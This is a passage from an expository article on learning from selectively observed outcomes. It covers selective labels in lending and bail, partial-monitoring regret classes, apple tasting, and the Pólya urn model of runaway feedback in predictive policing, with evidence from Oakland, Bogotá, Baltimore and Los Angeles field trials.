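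Training on data from all applicants sets *θ* to 0. The model then gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying, which is too low, but everyone gets a loan. If the lender instead starts with any *θ* above 0, it refuses nine applicants in ten. It sees outcomes only for the tenth it accepts, all of whom repay, so retraining raises *θ* to *B*. If *B* is 5, the model predicts 99.3% repayment among the people it accepts, which is almost exactly right, and 0.7% among those it refuses, all of whom would have repaid. Since *B* can be arbitrarily large, *θ* can end up arbitrarily far from its correct value.

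Their remedy keeps the refused applicants in the training data and assumes close to the worst about them within a stated range. This limits how far the model can be from the one that full data would produce. A narrower range tightens that limit, but the lender needs knowledge from another source to justify the range.

### Lenient and strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for some decisions. The paper studies how to compare human decisions with a model's predictions, and its main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases that person. The judge may have noticed things that are missing from the file, so released defendants may differ from detained ones even when their files look the same.

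The team's method, called contraction, relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 cases at random. The strict judge releases 700 people, of whom 80 fail to return. The lenient judge releases 900. To test a program at the strict judge's release rate, researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 200 whom the program rates as riskiest. If 60 of the remaining 700 failed to return, the program would have had 20 fewer failures than the strict judge. All these outcomes are on record, so researchers don't have to guess what a detained person would have done. However, the method cannot test release rates above the lenient judge's 90%, and it leaves out the 100 people whom that judge detained, some of whom the program might have released.

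Later work has made this idea more rigorous. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the choice of judge as an instrumental variable, which affects whether the court sees an outcome but does not directly affect the outcome itself. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when judges use unrecorded information, the data generally give only a range for a program's performance. To get a single figure, researchers must assume that people with the same recorded features are equally risky whether or not a judge released them, and that every type of defendant has some chance of release.

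D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains where the range comes from, using his own experience with a small-loans company. When a model would have refused a loan that the loan officers had made, he could easily check its decision against repayment data. When the model would have approved someone the officers refused, he had no repayment data. Suppose 10% of applicants fall into this second group. If they would all have defaulted, the model was wrong about each of them and the officers were right. If they would all have repaid, the reverse is true. The difference between the two error rates is therefore uncertain by 20 percentage points, however many applicants there are.

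D'Amour's article comments on work by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, who show that a randomised trial can remove this uncertainty when people make the final decision in both arms. Suppose officers without AI advice approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 540 repay, and officers with advice approve 700 of another 1,000, of whom 610 repay. The advice led to 30 more bad loans and 70 fewer refusals of applicants who would have repaid. The total number of such applicants is unknown, but random assignment makes it about equal in both arms, so it cancels out in the comparison. For a model that decides alone, the trial still gives only a range, though a narrower one than Lakkaraju and colleagues' comparison with the most lenient decision-maker.

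Lenders who skip this work and test a model only on approved applicants get misleading results. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites findings that such tests systematically misstate the model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants as a group. *Hidden Tails* (2026) extends the use of ranges to the risk of extreme losses, and ranks further checks by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost.

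### Partial monitoring

Unlike a model being tested on old records, an agent that has to make decisions while it is still learning incurs losses from its mistakes. Partial monitoring is the mathematical theory of how much such an agent must lose when its feedback does not reveal those losses.

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) models this problem as a repeated game. In each round, the agent chooses an action while an opponent, representing the environment, chooses an outcome. One table gives the loss for each pair of action and outcome, and another gives the feedback. The agent knows both tables but sees only the feedback. Its regret over *T* rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action played in every round. For the best possible agent facing the worst possible outcomes, regret can grow in only four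 ways. The figures below omit constants, which vary by problem.

| Class | Growth of regret | *T* = 10,000 | *T* = 1,000,000 | What places a problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 | One action is best whatever the outcome |
| Easy | √*T* | 100 | 1,000 | The agent can compare any two competing actions using only actions at least as good as those two |
| Hard | *T*^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 | The agent can compare them, but sometimes only by taking a worse action |
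| Hopeless | *T* | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | Feedback cannot show which of the competing actions is better |

Antos and colleagues proved this for nearly all games with two outcomes, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for every finite game. The descriptions in the last column follow the plain-language account in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025).

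A rough calculation explains the two middle rates. Suppose one action is better than another by *Δ* per round. Because of random variation, the agent needs about 1/*Δ*² observations to tell which is better. In an easy problem it gets them by taking one of the two actions, so it loses at most *Δ* per observation and about 1/*Δ* in total while learning. An agent that never learns loses at most *ΔT* over *T* rounds. The loss is greatest when these two totals are equal, which happens when *Δ* is 1/√*T*, and the loss is then √*T*. In a hard problem each observation adds a fixed loss, say 1, so the total loss from learning is 1/*Δ*². That equals *ΔT* when *Δ* is *T*^(−1/3), and the loss is then *T*^(2/3). Antos and colleagues' example of a hard problem is a spam filter that can ask the user for the right answer, where each request adds as much loss as a mistake.

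A charity that awards grants and never learns whether they helped has a hopeless problem. So does the robot that cannot tell which of its readings is false, the one for cakes or the one for the shower. No amount of data from the same signal can solve a hopeless problem, so the agent needs a new kind of feedback. If the charity can visit recipients at a fixed cost per visit and see whether the grant helped, its problem goes from hopeless to hard.

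### Apple tasting, parole and patrols

The simplest case of learning only from what one accepts is called apple tasting. An orchard can taste an apple, which reveals whether it is rotten, or sell it untasted. Tasting a good apple counts as a loss of 1, because the orchard can no longer sell it, and so does selling a rotten one. Under Antos and colleagues' theorem, this problem is in the easy class because the action that reveals the outcome is sometimes also the best action.

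Lending has the same structure, with granting a loan corresponding to tasting. Over 10,000 applicants, a good learner's regret would therefore be in the hundreds at most if the constants are modest, while the lender that refuses everyone forgoes a profit of about 10,000. An agent that never takes the revealing action can do as badly in an easy problem as in a hopeless one, because the classes describe what the best agent can achieve.

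Real lenders also know something about each applicant. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) studied learners that choose among a set of rules for classifying items, where one rule classifies every item correctly. As the number of items, *T*, increases, the expected number of mistakes stays constant, grows as √*T* or grows as *T*, depending on the set of rules. The √*T* case arises only because the learner doesn't see every outcome.

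Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making with limited feedback*, applied apple tasting to parole, where a board learns whether someone reoffends only after releasing that person. Their method starts with a program that predicts reoffending. The board releases everyone whom the program considers safe, and occasionally releases others at random. The expected number of mistakes is at most

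*M*₊ + 2√(*TM*₋),

where *M*₊ and *M*₋ are the numbers of wrongful releases and wrongful detentions that the program would make if it saw every outcome. The second term balances two costs. If the board overrides the program with probability *p*, it takes on average 1/*p* wrongful detentions to expose each of the *M*₋ errors, or *M*₋/*p* in all. The overrides themselves cause at most *pT* wrongful releases. The sum is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*). With 10,000 cases and *M*₋ = 25, the board would override 5% of the program's detentions, and the two costs would be 500 each.

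This calculation counts a wrongful detention and a new crime as equally bad, and Ensign and colleagues accept that releasing prisoners at random may not be tenable. They suggest assigning cases to judges at random instead, so that a prisoner's release depends partly on chance. This would work only if the average judge released each type of prisoner about half the time, which is unlikely for convicted murderers. In less dangerous settings, random audits deliberately introduce the same element of chance.

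Policing looks harder because the loss is the number of crimes that officers miss, which nobody records. Ensign and colleagues got around this by making the strong assumption that each officer catches exactly one crime if there is one left to catch in the area. With *k* officers and *C* crimes, the number of missed crimes is *C* minus the number caught, and the number of idle officers is *k* minus the number caught. The difference is *C* − *k* wherever the officers go. The plan that leaves the fewest officers idle therefore also misses the fewest crimes, and the department can count idle officers.

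In the paper's example, four officers cover three areas with 2, 1 and 4 crimes. If the department sends 1, 3 and 0 officers, they catch two crimes and miss five, and two officers are idle. Sending 2, 1 and 1 would leave no officers idle and miss three crimes, so both counts fall by two. When the number of idle officers is used as a substitute for the number of missed crimes, regret grows as √*T*, compared with the *T*^(2/3) that a more general theorem would give.

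The substitute fails if officers overlook offences in one area and record trivial ones in another, because the number of crimes they catch then no longer depends only on how many there are. The method also works only if the department keeps trying different allocations of officers. If software sends officers wherever they have recorded the most crime, it can settle on one area regardless of the true crime rates. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a model based on drawing coloured balls from an urn.

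## A mathematical model of runaway feedback in predictive policing

Runaway feedback is a loop that moves an agent's estimate further and further from the true value. Ensign and colleagues modeled it with an urn model, a simplified version of PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will happen. They solved the model mathematically and then tested their conclusions on PredPol's own formula.

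### The aftershock formula

PredPol's formula comes from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake raises the chance of further shocks nearby for a while, and a burglary can likewise make another one close by more likely. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that police in Los Angeles and Kent tried out. The software divides a district into squares with sides of 150 metres and calculates for each square

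*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*)).

*λ*(*t*) is the expected number of crimes per day at time *t*, and *μ* is the square's steady background rate. The sum runs over the recorded crimes, which happened at times *tᵢ*. Each crime initially raises *λ* by *θω*, and this increase fades at the rate *ω*. Over time, the increase adds up to *θ*, the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers. The software estimates these numbers from the previous 365 days of records and gives officers a map of the 20 squares with the highest expected rates.

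Suppose *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1 per day. A square with a background rate of 0.02 and recorded crimes one and three days ago scores 0.02 + 0.018 + 0.015, for a total of 0.053. It ranks above a square with a background rate of 0.04 and no recent crime. If police record nothing new in either square for ten days, the first square's score falls to 0.032 and it ranks below the second.

But if officers go to the first square because of its score and discover an offence, the score jumps again, and the new record also raises the estimate of *μ* for the next year. The formula has no term for the presence of police, so it cannot distinguish a crime triggered by an earlier one from a crime recorded only because officers came back. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that earthquakes don't have this problem, since seismographs are everywhere. The record of earthquakes doesn't depend on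 where anyone expected the next one.

### Two areas with the same crime rate

Ensign and colleagues replace the formula with a simple count. In their model, a police department has one officer and two areas to patrol. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, in one colour for Area 1 and another for Area 2. Each day the department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds a ball of that colour.

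Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of balls, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ the chances that a visit to each area uncovers a crime. The chance that the day ends with a new ball for Area 1 is then

*λ*₁ × *n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₂).

Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to equal its share of crime, so the correct share for Area 1 is *λ*₁/(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂).

If the two rates are equal, the correct share is 50%. Days without a discovery leave the urn unchanged, and each new ball belongs to Area 1 with a probability equal to Area 1's current share. This is a Pólya urn, which Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease.

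Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the officer makes three discoveries. The chance that all three are in Area 1 is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. The chance of two in Area 1 followed by one in Area 2 is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The other two orders are equally likely, so the chance of exactly two discoveries in Area 1 is also 1/4. By symmetry, Area 1 is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three of the discoveries. The same pattern holds for any number of discoveries, so in the long run Area 1's share of patrols is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

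*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the general result that the long-run share is a random draw from a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. Its average is the starting share, and its spread shrinks as the starting counts grow. The average is 60% whether the urn starts with 6 and 4 balls or with 600 and 400, but the standard deviation falls from 15 percentage points to 1.5. A department with long records will therefore keep sending about 60% of its patrols to an area with half the crime. This error doesn't grow, but further discoveries don't correct it.

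### Two areas with different rates

Now suppose that a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in Area 1 and 11% of the time in Area 2. The correct share for Area 2 is 11/21, or 52.4%. If *x* is Area 1's current share of the balls, the average change in *x* has the same sign as

*x*(1 − *x*)(*λ*₁ − *λ*₂).

This is negative for every *x* between 0 and 1, so the share drifts down until Area 2 has all the patrols. Renlund (2010) proves the theorem behind this conclusion in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*. The starting counts affect the limit only if the rates are equal.

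Renlund also uses urns of this kind to model a learner that repeats whatever has been rewarded. Similarly, a department that wanted as many discoveries as possible would send every patrol to Area 2. But its records would then be a poor guide to where crime happens, because they would eventually show almost all crime in Area 2, although 48% of it happens in Area 1.

### How quickly patrols become concentrated

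The limit describes what happens after infinitely many visits, and the urn can take extremely long to get near it. In a continuous-time version of the model, each ball produces new balls of its own colour at its area's rate, independently of the others. The counts then grow roughly as e^(*λ*₁*t*) and e^(*λ*₂*t*), and eliminating *t* gives

*n*₁ ∝ *n*₂^(*λ*₁/*λ*₂).

Pemantle states this law for urns that add a fixed number of balls after each draw, and *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) describes the same independent growth when the additions are random.

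Suppose the department starts with an even split and Area 2's records grow by a factor of *g*. With rates of 10% and 11%, Area 1's records grow by *g*^(10/11), so the ratio of Area 2's records to Area 1's becomes *g*^(1/11). That ratio reaches nine to one only when *g* is 9¹¹, or about 31 billion. Even hundredfold growth in Area 2's records would raise its share of patrols only from 50% to 60%.

A wider gap between the rates changes the result a great deal. Ensign and colleagues used rates of 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 for three areas of Oakland, California. These are average numbers of incidents rather than probabilities, so one visit can add several balls.

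| Crime rates in the two areas | Growth in the busier area's records needed to go from an even split to nine to one |
|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 31 billion-fold |
| 2.82 and 3.69 | 11,000-fold |
| 2.36 and 3.69 | 444-fold |
| One rate twice the other | 81-fold |
| One rate three times the other | 27-fold |

Deleting old records also speeds things up. Take the rates of 3.69 and 2.82, with 500 records for each area at the start and one visit a day. At average rates, it would take *D* = 1.73 million days, or about 4,700 years, to reach nine to one. If each record instead has a probability *p* of being deleted each day, the time falls to

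ln(1 + *pD*)/*p*.

With *p* = 1%, that is 976 days. If records last a year on average, that rises to about eight and a half years. Deletion keeps the total small, so each new record moves the share more. PredPol discards everything older than 365 days, so the urn without deletion is a poor guide to PredPol's speed.

Deleting old records also removes the stable but incorrect split of patrols that equal crime rates produce. Pemantle describes an urn in which later additions are larger than earlier ones, which affects the shares in the same way as shrinking the old counts. If the additions remain a large enough fraction of the urn, one colour eventually takes over completely. With equal crime rates and steady deletion, all patrols would therefore end up in one area, determined by chance. An area that starts with 60% of the records has a 60% chance of getting all the patrols.

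### Adding residents' reports

So far every ball has represented a discovered incident, a crime recorded because police were present. Police also record reported incidents, which residents call in. These come from both areas regardless of where the officer is, and Ensign and colleagues assume that they arrive in proportion to each area's actual crime.

Let *w*ᵈ and *w*ʳ be the weights that the department gives to discovered and reported incidents, and let *x* be the share of patrols in Area 1. On an average day, the urn gains

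- *λ*₁(*w*ᵈ*x* + *w*ʳ) for Area 1
- *λ*₂(*w*ᵈ(1 − *x*) + *w*ʳ) for Area 2.

The share stops drifting when Area 1's part of these additions equals *x*. That condition gives a quadratic equation:

*w*ᵈ(*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)*x*² + [*w*ʳ(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂) − *w*ᵈ(*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)]*x* − *w*ʳ*λ*₁ = 0.

The left side is negative at *x* = 0 and positive at *x* = 1, so exactly one solution lies between 0 and 1. The urn converges to this solution from any starting state, by Renlund's theorem.

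For the Oakland rates of 3.69 and 2.82 with equal weights, the equation becomes 0.87*x*² + 5.64*x* − 3.69 = 0, and *x* is 59.9%. The correct share is 3.69/6.51, or 56.7%. For 3.69 and 2.36, the limit is 65.9% and the correct share is 61.0%. Reports therefore turn a complete takeover into an error of three to five percentage points. How much they help depends on their weight:

| Discovered incidents' share of the total weight | Limit with rates 3.69 and 2.82 | Limit with rates 3.69 and 2.36 |
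|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reports also make the urn settle much sooner. With equal weights, an area's share of patrols moves about four-fifths of the way from its starting value to the limit by the time the records have grown tenfold. If the limit is 65.9%, an area that started with 99% of the patrols would then have about 72%. The limit is therefore a useful guide to practice when reports make up a large part of the data, but not when the data contain only discoveries.

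The model best describes crimes that victims rarely report. The Los Angeles trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims often report. Drug offences rarely have a victim who calls the police, so incidents that officers discover make up more of the record and the feedback loop is stronger.

### Discarding some of the discoveries

Ensign and colleagues propose a fix that changes only the data fed into the forecasting software. The department discards a share of the incidents police discover in each area, equal to the share of patrols it sends there. If 80% of patrols go to Area 1 and the rest to Area 2, it discards 80% of the incidents discovered in Area 1 and 20% of those discovered in Area 2.

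Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%. Over 1,000 days, the officer makes 800 visits to Area 1 and discovers 80 crimes, of which the department keeps 16. The officer makes 200 visits to Area 2 and discovers 20 crimes, of which the department also keeps 16. The two areas' records grow equally, so each area's share of the records moves towards 50%. If Area 2's rate is 11% instead, the department keeps 17.6 crimes from Area 2 on average, and the ratio of 16 to 17.6 matches the ratio of the two crime rates.

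In general, Area 1 gains *x* × *λ*₁ × (1 − *x*) balls per day and Area 2 gains (1 − *x*) × *λ*₂ × *x*. Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so the ratio of the gains is *λ*₁/*λ*₂. Reported incidents need no such filter, because their number does not depend on where police go. A department can also make the repair with the urn itself, by drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a new one only if the two differ in colour. Survey statisticians use a more general method, weighting each record by one over its inclusion probability.

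The repair works slowly if patrols are already very unequal. An urn that starts with 609 balls for one area and 7 for another would send 98.9% of patrols to the first, and the department would discard almost everything officers found there. At rates of 3.69 and 2.36, the urn would gain only about one ball every 15 visits. The repair also requires some patrols in both areas, because the department would have no discoveries to keep from Area 2 if officers never went there.

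### Simulations with Oakland data

Ensign and colleagues tested the model with data from a 2016 study of Oakland by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The three areas started with 609, 379 and 7 recorded incidents and had estimated crime rates of 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. The first area had 87 times as many records as the third, but an estimated crime rate only about 1.6 times as high.

The team ran each urn 1,000 times, with a deletion rate of 0.01. When the urn contained only discovered incidents, patrols moved towards the area with 609 records and away from that area's correct share, 56.7%. Reported incidents reduced the error but did not remove it, and the repair brought the urn to the correct share. At average rates, with one visit a day, an urn that starts with 609 and 379 balls would increase the first area's share of patrols from 62% to 66% after a year, or to 76% if the department also deletes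 1% of its records each day.

The team then ran 300 simulations of PredPol's own formula, each covering a year. The formula also produced runaway feedback, which the team corrected by filtering the discovered incidents before they entered the software. These simulations are better evidence about PredPol than the urn, because the formula accounts for when each crime happened. But the researchers still set the rates at which the simulated officers discovered crimes.

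Those rates come from estimates of drug use, which critics of the original study questioned. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explains that the estimates combine a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population based on census data. They count drug users where those users live, although people also use drugs elsewhere. Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors, often at home, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than selling. Critics also objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum chose drug crime because health surveys provide a comparison that doesn't come from the police, and argues that the same loop would arise with any crime whose records depend on patrols. This argument supports the existence of the loop but doesn't establish how large its effect is, which depends on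 the proportion of discovered incidents in the data.

### The model's assumptions

The urn model makes four main assumptions. The department randomly chooses an area to patrol, with probability proportional to the number of crimes recorded there, and it keeps only a count of crimes. Police discover crimes, and residents report them, at the true crime rate. Patrols don't change the crime rate.

PredPol sends officers to the highest-ranked squares instead of choosing at random, and this rule can give worse results than the urn. Suppose Area 1 has 51 records and a crime rate of 10%, while Area 2 has 49 records and a crime rate of 11%. A department that always picks the area with more records will never visit Area 2, whereas the urn would eventually favour it. Giving reports the same weight as discoveries would not help, because Area 1 would gain an average of 0.20 records a day from both sources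 together, and Area 2 only 0.11 from reports. The repair would also fail. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* about a 2022 simulation in which PredPol produced hotspots from evenly spread crime. Police went only to the ten top-ranked regions, so the limited number of patrols might explain the hotspots even if the forecasts were sound.

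The urn model counts crimes but ignores their dates, so it leaves out the term in PredPol's formula that makes a crime's influence fade over time. A short run of discoveries can therefore move PredPol's patrols for a few days in a way that the urn doesn't show. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97% of the squares on a given day's map were also on the next day's, but only 62% were still there after 30 days. Patrols that follow such a map shift more than they would in an urn model with hundreds of balls.

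The assumption about true rates matters more, because the repair depends on it too. Discarding records corrects for how often police go to each area, but not for differences in how they record crime there. Suppose officers record 80% of the crimes they could discover in Area 1 but only 50% in Area 2. If the true rates are 10% and 11%, the recorded rates are 8% and 5.5%. The ordinary urn then sends every patrol to Area 1, even though it has less crime. The repaired urn sends 59% of patrols there, although the correct share is 48%.

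Brantingham (2018), in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, reasons that an officer who is biased against a group will tend to play down crimes against its members and exaggerate crimes by them. The officer might downgrade a burglary to trespassing in the first case, and upgrade trespassing to burglary in the second. Downgrading would bring too few patrols to the group's neighbourhood, and upgrading would bring too many. Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, also simulated how such changes would affect the formula. According to Semsar and colleagues, downgrading had to be substantial to shift the estimates noticeably, while upgrading did so at 10%. The simulations altered a fixed set of records and did not let the forecasts decide where police went next, so they show the size of the initial error but not how a feedback loop would change it.

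Residents of different districts can also report crime at different rates. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation based on Bogotá in which districts where fewer victims contacted the police got too few predicted hotspots, even though the data contained no discoveries by patrols. In the urn model, unequal reporting would shift the limit even if the department gave discoveries no weight.

Deterrence works against the feedback loop. If patrols prevent crime, the area that gets more of them will produce fewer discoveries per visit. Suppose that sending every patrol to an area would cut its crime by a fraction *k*, and sending half would cut it by *k*/2. With equal underlying rates, any deterrence at all pulls the urn towards an even split. With rates of 10% and 11%, Area 2 still gets every patrol unless *k* is above 1/11, or 9.1%. If *k* is 20%, Area 2's share of patrols settles at 71%,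 and a visit to either area then uncovers a crime 9.4% of the time.

Mohler and colleagues found some evidence of deterrence. They estimated that patrols guided by the formula reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, but that figure is for whole police divisions, so it can't be used directly as *k*. In the Southwest division, the formula's squares contained 4.7% of the target crimes on days when officers did not have its map and 3.9% on days when they did. Deterrence would produce such a drop, but the percentages are based on only 46 and 38 crimes, so the difference could easily be chance.

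Deterrence affects the repair much less than unequal recording does. With *k* at 20%, the repaired urn sends 52.1% of patrols to Area 2, compared with 52.4% if patrols deter nobody.

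## What studies of real policing data show

Ensign and colleagues proved that runaway feedback follows from the assumptions of their urn model. Whether it happens in a real city depends on conditions the model assumes: how much of the police record comes from patrols, whether officers go where the software sends them, and how much their presence prevents crime. Researchers have looked for this feedback by running forecasting formulas on real data and by studying police forces that used them.

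### Drug records in Oakland

The best-known evidence is Lum and Isaac's 2016 study of Oakland, which also supplied the data for the urn simulations. It used a 2011 health survey to estimate where drug users lived, then compared those estimates with the places where police recorded drug crime. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, estimated drug use was widespread and about equally common among racial groups. But the police records clustered in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, which are mostly poor and non-White.

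Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on the 2010 drug records to forecast every day of 2011. Officers who followed the forecasts would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of White people. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum concludes that the formula would have sent officers back to communities they were already over-policing.

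The comparison with the health survey is good evidence of selective observation, because patrols don't affect the survey's answers. The evidence for a loop is weaker. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation that investigates technology, pointed out that the study used no forecasts that PredPol had actually supplied to police. Lum's claim is also conditional. In HRDAG's answers to critics, Lum says that if police find more crime in the targeted places, the formula will recommend those places increasingly often, even if the records were representative at the start.

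PredPol defends itself by saying that it leaves out arrests, drug offences and traffic stops, and so relies mainly on crimes that victims report. Lum replies that Oakland's records also included incidents without an arrest. Such records would give a fair picture only if police knew about drug crime equally well everywhere but made arrests only in poor and minority neighbourhoods. Lum's reply is a good answer for drug crime, but PredPol's defence needs a separate test for burglary.

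### Victims' reports in Bogotá

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) excludes crimes that police discovered themselves. It starts from a survey in which Bogotá's chamber of commerce asked roughly 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 urban districts, and the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33%.

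The team simulated six years of crime to match these figures, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. It trained one model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each model picked the 50 squares with the highest expected crime, out of nearly 900 one-kilometre squares. The simulated crimes followed the same type of formula that the models used, so nearly all the difference between the two models came from reporting.

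In the district of Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims of crime and 13% of those victims reported it, so about 2.3% of residents reported a crime. In Kennedy, 13% were victims and 28% of them reported it, which gives 3.6%. Police records therefore show over 50% more crime per resident in Kennedy, although its residents were victims less often. The model trained on reports predicted only 20.4% of the true number of hotspots in Usaquén, but 126.1% in Kennedy. In a third district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, a square needed on average 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to become a predicted hotspot. A simpler model based on a moving average made similar errors.

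These errors did not track the wealth of a district. Reporting rates were below average both in Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and in Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums and a rate of 17%. Poor or minority victims also do not always report less. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairs. On those figures, reports alone would overstate assault in Black neighbourhoods relative to others.

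A police force could try to correct its forecasts by dividing them by each district's reporting rate. When the team did this, the number of hotspots in each district became roughly right, but the model often chose the wrong squares. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each have ten crimes. By chance, police may hear of none in the first and three in the second, and dividing by the district's 13% reporting rate gives estimates of 0 and 23.

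Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would need a reporting rate for every square. If a tenth of residents are victims and a fifth of victims report, measuring one square's rate with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 64 victims, and finding them takes about 640 interviews. Covering the whole city would take more than half a million. Surveys also usually record where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

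The Bogotá simulation has no feedback, because patrols in it affect neither crime nor reporting, though in practice they may affect both. The team cites research from Milwaukee, where residents of Black neighbourhoods became much less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Policing that loses a neighbourhood's trust could therefore lower its recorded crime, the reverse of the feedback loop in the urn model.

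### Old and new forecasting methods in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues simulated the feedback loop with real crime records from Baltimore, where police began using predictive models around 2018. They also compared predictive software with the method it replaced. Lum had told Science News that police would be better off sticking with pins on a map, because everyone can see what the pins stand for.

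The older method, hot-spot policing, sends officers to places where recorded crime has been most concentrated. The team modeled it with kernel density estimation, which spreads each crime over the area around it and adds up the results. One version used the past month's records, which is closer to what police do, and the other used about a year's, as PredPol does. Unlike PredPol's formula, neither gives extra weight to the newest crimes in its data.

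The simulation started on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. On the first day, each method placed officers using all earlier recorded crimes. After that, a crime in a neighbourhood with *k* officers had a probability of detection of

1 − 0.5*ᵏ*,

which is 50% with one officer, 75% with two, 94% with four and zero with none. In half of the settings, residents also reported each crime with a probability of 40%, an average based on national reporting rates. Only detected and reported crimes joined the records that decided the next day's patrols. The team tried 40 and 400 officers, with and without residents' reports, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults. That made eight settings, each of which it ran 20 times.

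PredPol did best on average, detecting the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also produced the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average share of officers in five settings, and the smallest gap in officers relative to crime in six. But on the final day, the hot-spot method using a year's records detected the most crime in six settings.

All three methods also became less fair over time in some settings. The table shows how many of the eight settings had a widening gap.

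| Gap that widened over 300 days | PredPol | Hot-spot method, one month | Hot-spot method, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods, in officers | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's gaps also grew fastest on most measures, so its averages might not stay better over a longer run. The exception was the racial gap in the share of officers, which usually changed fastest under the one-month hot-spot method.

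The direction of PredPol's bias depended on the data, with patrols shifting towards Black neighbourhoods when it used assault records and mostly towards White ones when it used all crimes. With all crimes, places such as Mount Vernon and Canton often received a larger share of officers than their share of crime. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations. The shift towards White neighbourhoods accounts for some of the apparent improvements in racial fairness. If patrols start out concentrated in Black neighbourhoods, this shift narrows the gap until the two are equal, and may then widen it in the other direction.

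Baltimore's crime also moved around during 2019, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from feedback. A setting that gave each method every crime, detected or not, would have separated the two effects, but all eight settings filtered the records. The team also had to treat the police database as a complete list of crimes, so a method that looks fair compared with recorded crime could still be unfair compared with true crime. Using a single reporting rate for the whole city leaves out the differences in reporting that caused the errors in Bogotá.

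### What the field trials measured

A field trial can test whether patrols prevent crime, unlike the Baltimore simulation, in which they never do. Mohler and colleagues compared PredPol's formula with crime analysts in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the formula and an analyst separately marked 20 squares for each shift, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The formula's squares contained 4.2% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on days when officers had its map. The analysts' squares contained 2.2% on their days, so the formula was clearly better at locating recorded crime.

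The evidence that it reduced crime is weaker. The 7.4% reduction comes from the relationship between each day's crime and the minutes officers spent in the marked squares, and the random draw did not set those minutes. Officers went to the squares between calls, so a day with more crime may have left them less time to go. That would produce the same relationship even if the patrols deterred no crime.

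The corresponding reduction for the analysts' maps was 3.5%. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) acknowledge that the data are too imprecise to show that the formula did better. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is only about three-quarters of its standard error.

Results elsewhere vary. A randomised trial by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistically significant reduction in crime. A randomised trial in Pittsburgh, described by Akpinar and colleagues, reported that serious violent crime was 34% lower in temporary hotspots and 24% lower in long-standing ones. *What Works in American Policing*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, argues that more rigorous tests have produced more modest results, and notes that several of the Los Angeles study's authors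 had a financial stake in PredPol.

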